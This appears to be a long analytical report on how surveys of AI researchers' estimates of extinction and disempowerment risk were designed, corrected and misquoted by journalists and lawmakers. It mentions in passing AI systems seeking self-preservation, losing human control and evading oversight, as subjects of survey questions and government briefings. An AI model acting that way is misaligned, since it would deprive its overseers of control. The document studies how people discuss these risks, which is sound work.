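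The London team would report that 3% of this group are most worried about existential risk. AI Impacts would report that the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, and that every respondent put it at 5% or more. Both reports would be correct, but it would be strange to say that "only 3% worry about the apocalypse" when all 100 people see a one in 20 chance of it.

If all 100 raised their estimate to 10%, or lowered it to 0.1%, the same three people might still be the only ones to name extinction. The 3% figure and AI Impacts' median of 5% can therefore both be correct.

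One recent study asked for both priorities and probabilities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* was a Delphi study, a method in which experts usually answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers in between. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) picked out a few risks as most important, including weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. They also gave 18 of the 24 risks on their list a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Obviously 18 risks can't all be somebody's top worry. (The bar for "catastrophic" was much lower than extinction, since a financial loss of $100 billion was enough.)

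The 3% is still hard to reconcile with AI Impacts' probabilities taken at face value. In 2023, 47% of respondents asked its general extinction question put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more. Someone who believed that would surely name the risk before hype, yet at most 12% of the London respondents named anything of the kind. Doubts about whether advanced AI is possible don't explain the mismatch. About half of the respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, and even among them only 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed.

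Perhaps many researchers who write "10%" on a questionnaire don't hold that belief very firmly. Or perhaps people take "worries you" to be about daily life, just as a driver asked what worries her most about her car will mention repair bills, although she knows a crash could kill her. The two surveys also reached different people. Asking the same respondents both questions could distinguish between these explanations.

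### The case for an open question

O'Donovan and colleagues chose not to ask for the probability of a disaster because they thought the question would hide how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are, and would leave no room for people who think about risk in other terms. They also object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They cite work in the sociology of technology, which predicts that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than people one step removed.

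The results partly support this. About one in ten answers concerned hype or the public's misunderstanding of AI, which a survey about disasters could easily leave out. And 1% expressed fear that AI progress will stall, which is roughly the opposite of what AI Impacts asks about.

An open question also avoids suggesting a topic to respondents. Everyone who gets one of AI Impacts' extinction questions has to give a number or skip it, even if they had never thought about the subject. The 126 people who mentioned existential risk in the London survey did so without prompting.

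The method depends on somebody deciding what each answer means, though, and Karanam acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories. O'Donovan and colleagues do not report checking how often two people would sort the same answer the same way. There were 51 categories, and moving a few dozen answers from "alignment and control" to "existential risk" would raise the 3% only to 4% or 5%. A more basic problem is that asking people an open question about one worry can't show what they think about anything they didn't mention.

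### Which survey reached its people better?

The most detailed comparison comes from AI Impacts, which was defending its own work against a rival. It wrote in October 2025 that the London survey was 53% larger than its own 2023 survey but worse "in most relevant ways", and gave response rates of 4% for the London survey and 15% for its own.

O'Donovan and colleagues give their response rate as 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts puts it at 4%, counting only the 4,260 people whose answers O'Donovan's team used. The 15% response rate AI Impacts gives for its own survey includes people who answered something but didn't finish. The gap between the two surveys' response rates remains when both are measured the same way.

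| | London survey, 2024 | AI Impacts, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | 99,516 authors of papers on arXiv | about 20,000 authors at six leading venues |
| Payment | none | $50 |
| Reminders | two | four |
| Opened or started the survey | 7.6% | 18% |
| Finished it | 5.3% | 14% |
| Included in the results | 4.3% | 15% |

AI Impacts also complained that the choice of participants was "not transparent" and that the London team had apparently discarded 20% of the completed surveys. The team's 2026 paper addresses most of this. It describes the sampling step by step and reports that the team kept only completed surveys from people who had ticked "yes" on a consent form. Research ethics requires this, but it is odd that about 1,060 people completed the survey without agreeing to take part.

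A third complaint still stands. Unlike AI Impacts, O'Donovan and colleagues report no comparison of respondents with non-respondents, and say only that there was probably some self-selection. With such a low response rate, the share of all invited researchers who would name existential risk first could be well above or below 3%.

The London list has the advantage of being broader. It includes people in companies and government who post papers without publishing at the leading conferences, and 17% of respondents worked in low- and middle-income countries. Whether that makes it a better sample depends on whom a writer means by "AI researchers". A chemist who uses machine learning would belong on the London list but probably not on AI Impacts' list.

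So AI Impacts got a higher response rate, but that has no bearing on the main mistake in the coverage. Even if all 99,516 people had answered the London question, the result would still have been the share who put extinction first.

### The 78% who think researchers should be concerned

People who want to show that researchers do worry can cite Severin Field's survey of 111 experts, published in 2025. In the abstract of *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field reports that 78% agreed with the statement "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". (His results table has 77%.)

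Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at the NeurIPS conference, and about 10% responded. He also wrote to around 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and the AI safety researchers on the Cambridge fellowship where he did the work. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample. Even if they all agreed with the statement, leaving them out would lower the share who agreed only from 77% to about 75%. That change is smaller than the margin of error, which is about eight points.

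The survey's consent form also mentioned AI safety, and respondents rated their familiarity with terms such as "the AI alignment problem" before they got to the statement. People who find the topic silly could have left by then, and Field warns that people interested in safety may have been more likely to respond.

Even if the 78% is accurate, someone could agree with the statement without being very worried. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated", and 42% that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. If all respondents rated every statement, at least a fifth thought both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people exaggerate them. That is a sensible position, but a headline saying that 78% of experts fear catastrophe would misrepresent it.

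The Intelligibberish post also cites Field's figure, and correctly explains that someone can think catastrophic risk deserves study and still rank it below misinformation, which is the best objection to the post's own headline. The blogger also repeats a mistaken claim from Field's abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. In fact, 21% said they knew the idea well or fairly well, and Field's table shows that at least 37% had heard of it.

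Field has since worked with Douglas and Krueger on interviews with 25 leading researchers, held in August and September 2025 and reported in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of the researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. A risk is much more likely to be named as one of several top risks than as the "one thing" the London survey asked for, and 25 hand-picked people can't represent a profession. But the academics interviewed were more sceptical about explosive growth in AI's abilities than the researchers at leading companies were. This matters for interpreting the 3%, because more than three quarters of the London respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

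## What have survey authors corrected?

Survey authors have mostly corrected people who dismiss their results. AI Impacts has answered its critics at length but said much less to people who overstate its findings. Its most important clarification for anyone reporting the surveys came in October 2025, when it conceded that the answers don't show how likely researchers think literal extinction is.

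### From the first announcement to the 2024 summary

Grace (2022) announced the 2022 results in a short post on 4 August, promising more details later. She wrote that the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had become "about eight years shorter" since 2016. The forecast wait had shrunk from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date had moved only from 2061 to 2059. AI Impacts has since corrected its text, without drawing attention to the change, and now gives the 2022 survey's date as 2060 and the shift as one year.

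Grace was more open in the post about a different problem, admitting that she was "biasedly" leaving out the answers about full automation of labour, which in 2016 had given much later dates.

In March 2023 Grace published a chart of every respondent's answer to the outcome question, ordered by the probability each person gave to "extremely bad". Readers who had seen only the 5% median could now see how widely researchers disagreed. She was most struck by the "new big black bar of doom", her name for the growth since 2016 in the number of people who thought disaster very likely.

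On 4 April, eleven days after Harris and Raskin's podcast and their essay in the *New York Times*, Grace explained on Twitter what her team had done to avoid hearing mainly from worried researchers. A forum user who had called "half of AI researchers" misleading because only 17% of those invited had responded became more confident in the sample after learning about these precautions. In the same discussion, someone else objected that only 149 of the 738 respondents had answered the extinction question, unaware that AI Impacts had shown it to only some of them.

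The next clarification came out on 4 January 2024, the same day as the 2023 results, to prevent mistakes. In an illustrated summary, AI Impacts reported that median respondents gave "human extinction or similar" a chance of 5% or more, that between a third and a half of participants gave 10% or more, and that these figures came from four questions. Journalists who copied that sentence would have avoided most of the errors in that month's headlines.

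But the summary has its own error. It says that AI systems able to build a payment website or fine-tune a language model "are forecast to be feasible" within five years, and omits that the survey gave those milestones at least a 50% chance by 2028. Grace and her co-authors had also left out the probability in the abstract of their 2017 paper, and had since had more than six years to see journalists make the same omission.

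### The December 2024 reanalysis

In December 2024 Ben Weinstein-Raun, who co-wrote the paper on the 2023 survey, announced a new analysis of the survey's data in AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The analysis, Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), covers only the forecast dates, so it doesn't affect the figures about extinction.

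Adamczewski mainly objected that AI Impacts had published two dates 69 years apart and let readers choose the one they preferred. He treated high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation as two wordings of one question and combined the answers, with equal weight, into a single forecast.

| Forecast from the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
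| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

He gives 2110 as the date for full automation, but the date in the paper is 2116. His 50% date is 26 years later than the well-known 2047. His forecast also takes less time to rise from 20% to 80%: 55 years, compared with 79 for HLMI and almost 800 for full automation.

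Adamczewski's curve is steeper because it combines the respondents' curves by taking the median instead of the mean. Suppose five researchers put the chance of full automation by some early year at 0%, 0%, 5%, 10% and 85%. The median is 5%, but the single answer of 85% raises the mean to 20%. For a much later year, they answer 10%, 90%, 95%, 100% and 100%. The median is 95%, but the single answer of 10% lowers the mean to 79%. The median curve therefore starts lower and ends higher than the mean curve.

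Adamczewski rates his own confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low". He chose the median largely because it gives the same result whether one combines the respondents' probabilities or their years. The gap between 2047 and 2073 shows how much the date depends on choices that people who quote it don't mention, but it doesn't show that 2047 was a mistake.

He is far more confident that charts should show how much researchers disagree. In his version, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%. AI Impacts' own charts had a shaded band around the forecast that showed how precisely the survey had measured the average. The band was narrow because so many people had answered, but a casual reader could mistake it for the range of opinion. A band that covered 95% of the individual forecasts would fill almost the whole chart.

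Respondents each gave three estimates, but the gamma curve that AI Impacts fitted to them can pass through only two. One respondent gave a 90% chance of something happening within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%. Adamczewski used curves that match all three estimates and found that the combined forecast hardly changed. He also published his code. The earlier analysis required running a set of files by hand in an undocumented order, so outsiders would have struggled to check it.

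He recommends that writers with room for only one sentence say that experts think full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103. This range is better than a single year, though readers could miss that there is a one in five chance of an earlier date and a one in five chance of a later one.

### What changed in the journal version

When *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* came out in a journal in October 2025, ten months after the reanalysis, it still gave 2047 and 2116 and still used the mean. But it now explains that the shaded band is thinner for 2023 than for 2022 because more people took part, not because researchers had come to agree.

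The journal version also has a rewritten abstract. It drops the preprint's opening, "In the largest survey of its kind", and goes straight to bias, which one reader had complained didn't come up in the preprint until about page 20. The new abstract adds "Depending on how we asked" before the finding that 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. This wording makes clear that the range comes from different questions.

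The new abstract is a little too reassuring about bias. It says that most groups responded at similar rates. That may be true, but women, people in industry and highly cited authors were much less likely to take part. The abstract also still gives the optimists' 48% without the 58% for all respondents, an omission that probably misled The Independent.

### Extinction, or something similar

AI Impacts published its FAQ on 31 October 2025. Most of it defends the survey, but Grace also lists the survey's weaknesses. One is that respondents to the extinction questions give a single number for extinction and disempowerment together, so nobody can tell how they would divide it. This weakness affects nearly every headline about the survey.

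The survey would record the same 5% answer from two researchers who had different outcomes in mind. One might assign the full 5% to AI killing everybody. The other might consider extinction practically impossible but see a 5% chance that machines will permanently run the world while people live on without any say in it.

The question about extinction or disempowerment does set an upper limit on the probability of literal extinction, because a consistent respondent can't give extinction alone a higher probability than the two outcomes combined. If respondents were consistent, the 2023 median for literal extinction was at most 5%, and at most 47% of those who got the general extinction question would have put it at 10% or higher. The lower limit is zero, so a headline that says researchers see "at least" a 5% chance of extinction mistakes the upper limit for a lower one.

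Grace suspects that literal extinction makes up only a small part of the answers, based on respondents' written comments and her experience that AI researchers often say they worry more about other things. Both reasons are weak. Only a random subset of respondents got the open-ended questions, and someone who writes about disempowerment may also fear extinction. A researcher who worries more about misinformation than extinction could still mean extinction when she answers 5%.

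Grace argues that the distinction doesn't matter for many purposes, because either outcome would be a catastrophe. That is reasonable if the question is whether to take the danger seriously. But she also warns that the shorter phrase "risk of extinction" can mislead, because it may bring different causes to mind. A reader may picture an engineered virus, but better defences against viruses wouldn't stop governments and companies from handing one decision after another to machines until people can't take them back.

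This correction applies to AI Impacts' own wording as well as the public's. Its January 2024 summary described the three questions as "more directly about extinction". Headline writers could add just two words, "or similar", as the summary did elsewhere. In a future survey, AI Impacts could measure how much the broader wording changes the answers by asking some randomly chosen respondents about extinction alone.

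### Does AI Impacts correct exaggerations too?

The FAQ answers ten complaints, from skipped questions to pressure from funders, all of which are reasons to take the survey less seriously. None concerns claims such as "half of all AI researchers", although these had reached far more people than the complaints had.

Grace writes that the misunderstandings she wants to clear up have led people to underrate the survey's methods. She admits that the 2022 announcement was "terse" and may have contributed to misunderstandings about the methods, but she doesn't connect it with campaigners who left out disempowerment.

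The FAQ may focus on criticisms of the survey simply because people who distrust a survey complain to its authors, while people who overstate its results in a speech have no reason to get in touch. Grace says the FAQ covers the main concerns she knows about, and asks readers to email her any she has missed.

AI Impacts has also been willing to make its numbers look less certain or less dramatic. It published a reanalysis that made its best-known date 26 years later, and in the FAQ Grace relies on the 5% figure instead of the famous 10%.

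But none of these publications directly addresses the famous exaggerations. Tegmark's claim about "half of *all* AI researchers" is still in *Time*. "Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI", the paper on the 2023 survey, thanks him, so the survey team could easily have asked him to change the article, and may have done so.

### A 23% that was not a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, made a different kind of mistake and fixed it faster. In November 2025 it published the first results from a panel of more than 300 experts that it surveys monthly. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outperforms any human software engineer. The institute reported that the average expert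 gave this scenario a 23% chance.

The institute had asked the experts to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the closest match to reality. It hadn't asked how likely each scenario was, so their answers weren't probabilities that the scenarios would happen. Asking about a vote gives the question a definite answer, since people could argue indefinitely about whether the world matches a paragraph of description.

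Imagine a panel of 100 people and three experts who predict how it will vote:

- Ana is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23 enthusiasts to call it rapid anyway. She answers 23%, although she thinks there is almost no chance that the panel as a whole will choose "rapid".
- Ben sees a 23% chance of progress so spectacular that all 100 will call it rapid. Otherwise, he thinks, nobody will. On average he expects 23 votes, so he also answers 23%.
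- Carla is certain that 60 people will choose "rapid". She answers 60%, although she has no doubt that "rapid" will win.

Only Ben's answer is also his probability of rapid progress, because he expects the panel to be unanimous. In the same way, an election forecaster who predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

Readers objected that panellists would be choosing the *closest* scenario, so even a correct probability would not be the chance of everything in the description coming true. They also objected that the numbers weren't probabilities. The institute first promised to fix the wording about the closest match, then rewrote the result completely. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The institute made the same change in its online announcement,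 and also reworded the 28% it had reported for slow progress.

Nobody can tell whether the original wording overstated or understated how confident experts were about rapid progress. If most of them think like Ana, 23% was far too high, but if most think like Carla, their real probabilities could be well above the shares they predicted.

The institute corrected the mistake in the report itself, so anyone who opens it now gets the right version. AI Impacts has mostly put its clarifications in new posts, and its August 2022 announcement still says "eight years shorter". On the institute's own page, though, an automatically generated summary in the comments on the announcement still says that experts give very rapid progress "a 23% chance".

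### Did the corrected versions spread?

News outlets have left some clear errors uncorrected. In June 2026 Gizmodo still reported a 5% chance that AI would "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", and IFLScience still called the 5% median a mean. *Time*'s profile of Grace misreports a less frightening result. Pillay wrote there that researchers "all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research". In the survey, 70% of respondents wanted such research to have a higher priority than it does now, which is broad agreement but not unanimity. AI Impacts had published the 70% figure in its illustrated summary eight months before the profile appeared, and *Time* hadn't corrected the sentence by July 2026.

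Academics have been selective too. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 works that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results. Seven gave a date for human-level AI. Six of those gave only the earlier date, for HLMI, and the seventh also gave the later one, for full automation. This small sample supports his suspicion that publishing two dates leads people to quote only one. His own combined date has hardly replaced the HLMI date of 2047. A news story about the journal version in October 2025 led with 2047, as did a review of AI forecasting in 2026. It would be unfair to blame either, since AI Impacts' own paper did the same.

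Clarifications also attract less interest than results. On AI Impacts' blog, the illustrated summary of the 2023 survey had 40 likes when the reanalysis and the FAQ had six each. The FAQ was the newest post at that point, but the reanalysis had been up for most of a year.

Writers have preserved careful wording best when they could copy it from the original results. DailyAI's report on the 2023 survey reproduced AI Impacts' tweets and gave the 2116 date for full automation as well as 2047. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of "consequences as serious as human extinction", which keeps both the range and the broader outcome. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* mentions that the survey asked about extinction in several ways.

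Readers have also corrected each other, with mixed results. One forum writer claimed that "48% of researchers" saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, then changed this to a statement about a survey after commenters objected. But commenters also found a post in which repeated edits had paired the 48% from the outcome question with the wording of the loss-of-control question.

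## How have lawmakers and governments cited the surveys?

In January 2026 a British peer, Lord Strasburger, used the 2022 survey to argue for an international ban on developing superintelligent AI. He said a majority of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster as bad as extinction, but that holds for at most one of the three questions they answered. Few of the other politicians, witnesses and committees discussed here quoted a survey. Most relied on open letters, famous scientists or unnamed "experts", even where a survey would have been better evidence.

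### "A majority" in the House of Lords

Strasburger was speaking in the House of Lords, the unelected upper house of the British parliament, in a debate on whether the government should propose a moratorium on artificial superintelligence (ASI). He said that in the 2022 survey "a majority assigned at least a 10% chance" to ASI causing "an outcome as bad as human extinction". He called a moratorium and binding international regulation "our only hope". The blogger Lovkush collected quotations from the debate in *A pause on superintelligent AI*.

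"A majority" is wrong for the outcome question, where the share was 48%, and for the general extinction question, where it was less than half. It is probably right for the loss-of-control question, though the majority could have been as small as 82 to 80. But his sentence doesn't mention loss of control, which that question was about.

Strasburger described the outcome more accurately than most people who quote the figure, since "as bad as human extinction" can include permanent disempowerment. He described the technology less accurately, because AI Impacts asked about "future advanced AI systems", and a respondent could have been worried about systems well short of superintelligence. He was defending a ban on superintelligence, which would come too late if people lost control of weaker systems, as some respondents may have expected.

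Several versions of the claim appeared in the three years before it reached the Lords. Strasburger cited only "a 2022 survey of AI researchers", so the table shows the order in which the versions appeared, not who copied whom.

| Version | Who gave at least 10%? | To what? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-of-control question, 2022 | at least 81 of 162 respondents | inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment |
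| Harris and Raskin, March 2023 | 50% of AI researchers | inability to control AI causes extinction |
| Harari and colleagues, March 2023 | half of "over 700" | future AI systems cause extinction or similar disempowerment |
| Tegmark, April 2023 | half of all AI researchers | AI wipes out humanity |
| If Anyone Builds It, 2025 | 48% of 738 "attendees" | AI's outcome is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" |
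| Strasburger, January 2026 | "a majority" | ASI causes an outcome as bad as extinction |

Every retelling left out how many people answered the loss-of-control question. The essay in the *New York Times* was the first to leave out loss of control as well. Only some retellings mentioned disempowerment. The website's 48% comes from a different question, though it looks like a more precise version of "half". Only the last retelling said "a majority", which sounds stronger than "half" because "half" reminds a listener that the other half may disagree.

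By January 2026, the results of the 2023 survey had been public for two years. They would have supported the phrase "a majority" slightly better, but again only for the loss-of-control question.

He added that "reviews of expert reviews" suggest a 5% to 20% chance of an existential catastrophe, but named no review. The range fits AI Impacts' results for 2022 and 2023 if one mixes medians and means, since the lowest median was 5% and the highest mean was 20.5%. It would also fit a list of famous people's guesses.

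He then argued that even a 1% risk would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry. That argument doesn't depend on a majority of respondents putting the risk at 10%. He could have supported it better by citing the three quarters of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome a chance above zero.

AI Impacts asked researchers how likely a disaster is, not what governments should do about it, so its survey figures could not have supported the moratorium by themselves. Lord Tarassenko said in the same debate that general AI "carries real risks" but that a moratorium would be unenforceable. Lovkush notes that the minister who replied for the government did not directly mention superintelligence. She came closest when she said that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models, tracks abilities that could help AI evade human control.

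Other peers described experts' forecasts without mentioning a survey. Lord Clement-Jones said that "many experts" predict superintelligence could arrive within five to ten years, while Lord Patel said that "the timelines are long". Researchers' answers in the 2023 survey varied enough that each peer could find support in them.

On 3 February, Lord Ranger told the Lords what "most experts predict" about artificial general intelligence, which he equated with "the singularity" (Parallel Parliament transcript, 2026). Only a survey can support a claim about "most experts", because it describes a whole group, whereas a long enough list of names can justify "many experts".

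### What the briefing said and what the speaker said

Peers had already debated the control of advanced AI on 8 January. Before that debate, the House of Lords Library, which prepares background papers for members, published a briefing on how people might lose control of AI. The briefing describes the likelihood as uncertain and reports that experts disagree about "when, if ever," AI that actively undermines human control will become a significant risk. It gives no percentages from surveys or individuals.

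The briefing quotes Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, more carefully than at least one speech in the debate does. The Library includes his warning about "potential future risks" from AI systems that may evade human control, and his assurance that he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios". According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), the speaker started the quotation just after "potential future", so McCallum seemed to be warning simply of "risks".

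The same speaker quoted the 2023 statement by scientists and company heads that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", but left out the words that follow, "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The omission makes the statement sound more exclusively focused on AI than it is, though the speaker presented it as a personal opinion that AI should be *the* global priority.

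The speaker also claimed that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had put the chance of AI "destroying humanity" at 10% or more. Amodei's 25% estimate was for things going "really, really badly", which could include many disasters that humanity survives. The speaker also chose one person's estimate over those of thousands of surveyed researchers.

A peer who feared that AI might eliminate or enslave humanity pointed colleagues to a paragraph of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). The peer said the committee saw a "non-zero likelihood" of a disaster on that scale, and took this to mean "a remote chance", according to Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*. But "non-zero" could mean 0.001% or 60%, so the phrase is hard to prove wrong and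 gives lawmakers almost no idea of how likely the disaster is.

The Library was cautious and didn't quote the surveys, which avoided misquoting them but had a similar drawback. To show that people disagree about whether superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence, it cites one article by a campaigner for a ban and another about experts who think the fears are overdone. A peer who read both would know that there are two sides, but not whether experts divide evenly or 95 to 5. They could have learned from the 2023 survey that 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance and that 42% gave it less than 5%.

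### Witnesses in the US Senate

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, gave evidence to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. His written statement represents only his own views, so it has less authority than a committee's report. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told senators that "many AI researchers", including himself and his fellow prizewinners Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, had significantly revised their estimates of when AI would reach human level. He wrote that all three now expected this within a few years to a couple of decades.

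Bengio was right about the direction of the change, but the best survey evidence available that July didn't support him. AI Impacts' combined forecast had barely moved between 2016 and 2022. The 2022 answers predated ChatGPT, which Bengio named as one of the reasons for the change. In AI Impacts' next survey, that October, the forecast date moved 13 years earlier.

Senator Richard Blumenthal told the witnesses at the hearing that their views were objective and based on facts, and that many more experts had spoken of a threat to humanity's existence. A witness's judgment gains authority when a legislator repeats it in this way. But Bengio, one of the witnesses, had written that there was "a lot of uncertainty about the most extreme risks".

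In December 2023 the Senate's majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held a forum on long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios". *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, published by his office, lists at least fifteen guests. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), Schumer introduced the subject by recalling the open letter that had asked for a six-month pause in AI development. Neither he nor three of the most worried guests mentioned a survey.

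Bengio, who was one of them, again cited the three prizewinners' forecasts in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), but the range was now "a few years to a few decades". The three disagreed about the danger, since LeCun considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, but a senator could easily have assumed that they agreed.

Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, wrote in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) that "every single AI researcher" he had spoken to in the past year thought artificial general intelligence was much closer than previously estimated. The people Russell talks to are not a random sample. The 2023 AI Impacts survey later found a shift in the same direction, but AI Impacts didn't ask the same people twice, so the survey can't show how many individuals had changed their minds.

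Malo Bourgon's omission of the surveys is the most surprising, because he is the chief executive of MIRI, whose logo had appeared prominently on the 2022 survey. In *Written statement*, Bourgon (2023) said that "a growing number of AI researchers" thought human-level AI increasingly likely within a decade. The next survey's results, which AI Impacts published a month after the forum, give this claim some support, but the combined forecast put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2031 at only 20%.

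The survey would have given less support to Bourgon's main claim. He wrote that human extinction is the most likely result if developers build smarter-than-human AI before anyone has solved the problem of aligning its goals with people's. In 2022 only 9% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 50% or more. They weren't told to assume that the problem remains unsolved, so the two estimates don't conflict directly. Still, the survey would have shown senators that Bourgon was much more pessimistic than most researchers.

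### The critic who cited a survey

Hodan Omaar, an analyst at a Washington think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, did cite a survey of experts at the forum. She was there to criticise talk of "God-like AI". Omaar (2023) compared such talk with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth.

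Omaar's source was a 2020 survey about how an AI catastrophe might happen, not one of AI Impacts' surveys. Sam Clarke, Jonas Schuett and a co-author had published it online in 2021. Omaar quoted them as writing that it is "no longer clear which AI risk scenarios experts find most plausible". That is a comment on the state of the debate, not a count of anyone's answers. She didn't report who had taken part or what they had said.

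The quotation suited her argument that governments should understand the possible dangers better before choosing how to respond. She proposed an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial life, that would develop tests for artificial general intelligence and raise the alarm if anyone built it.

Omaar was also fairer to the other side than her comparison with the collider suggests. She wrote that some experts warn about advanced AI while others dismiss the risks, and that policymakers can't know which group is right, so they have to deal with the possibility. She could have added that experts don't fall into two separate camps, since about a quarter of respondents to the 2022 survey gave an extremely bad outcome a chance above zero but below 10%.

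The computer scientist Andrew Ng was more dismissive, telling the forum in *AI is a General Purpose Technology with numerous beneficial uses* that fears of catastrophe were "vastly overhyped". AI Impacts' 2023 survey results, available a month later, gave his view some support, because 55% of the researchers asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. The same survey also included a figure that Bengio could have cited for his view.

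### Two hundred interviews and "some researchers"

In 2024 the US State Department received a report it had commissioned from a company called Gladstone AI. Egan wrote in a CNN story, *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, that the report was based on interviews over more than a year with more than 200 people, including AI executives, cybersecurity researchers, weapons experts and national security officials.

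The company's more than 200 interviews don't provide percentages as a survey would. Interviews are good for finding out what insiders fear and why, but they can't show how common those fears are unless the interviewers choose people by a rule and ask them all the same question. The State Department didn't adopt the company's conclusions by commissioning the report, so a politician who attributes the warning to "the State Department" gives it an authority it doesn't have.

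The source of a number can be even harder to identify when lawmakers speak aloud. Citizen Portal's *Expert witness warns unregulated AI could pose catastrophic risk*, a summary of a 2026 US Senate session, reports that the chair asked whether a 10–20% figure "cited by some researchers" might be exaggerated. The question also concerned Hinton, whose personal estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within three decades is 10–20%, as Common Dreams has reported. A listener could have taken the figure for a survey result, especially because the means for the 2023 survey's extinction questions fall in the same range.

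The witness replied that the risk was probably "a lot higher than 20%" and cited a recent paper by his own team. But he was talking about the risk "that we basically end civilization as we know it". Civilisation could end without everybody dying, so he may have been giving a higher number for a more likely event rather than raising Hinton's estimate.

### Open letters in California

Legislators' staff write committee analyses to explain a bill before a vote, which makes them the most official documents discussed here. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have required companies to take precautions against their most powerful AI models causing disasters. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), written for a hearing on 2 April, discusses "the existential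 risks that many believe unfettered AI advancement poses".

To show that many believe this, the committee quoted the letter asking for a six-month pause and the one-sentence statement on extinction. It named some signatories, including Bengio, Hinton and the heads of leading AI companies. The results of the 2023 survey, released three months earlier, would have been better evidence for "many", since a letter includes only people who sign it.

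The committee also described signatories less carefully than AI Impacts describes its respondents. It called 1,200 endorsers of an earlier set of principles "leading experts in the field of AI" and gave Stephen Hawking, a physicist, as one of its two examples. The statement on extinction came from the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored the bill. The analysis mentions both organisations but not the connection between them.

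In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) reproduced the whole passage, with credit. The two letters therefore appear in the official papers of both houses, but the repetition adds no evidence. The Assembly committee opened with a newer letter, in which AI company employees warned of a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". It came close to adopting this claim from a small group of insiders as its own when it repeated those words in its assessment and called the bill a strong framework for oversight in the face of that danger.

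A survey figure for extinction would have been only loosely relevant to SB 1047, which covered "critical harms" such as an AI-assisted attack that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that does $500 million of damage. A researcher could consider extinction impossible and still expect harm on that scale. AI Impacts' extinction questions don't cover such harm, so nobody could have used them to estimate how many researchers considered it realistic.

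Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, opposed the bill. In a letter to Wiener that August, published by the committee's Democrats, she called it "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks". She thought it largely ignored "demonstrable" problems such as misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs. She too could have quoted the 2023 survey, in which 86% of the researchers asked thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

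Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Wiener introduced another bill, SB 53, in 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) described the earlier bill as an attempt to prevent catastrophic harms "that many experts have warned of". That is accurate, but "many" could mean 5% of experts or 95%.
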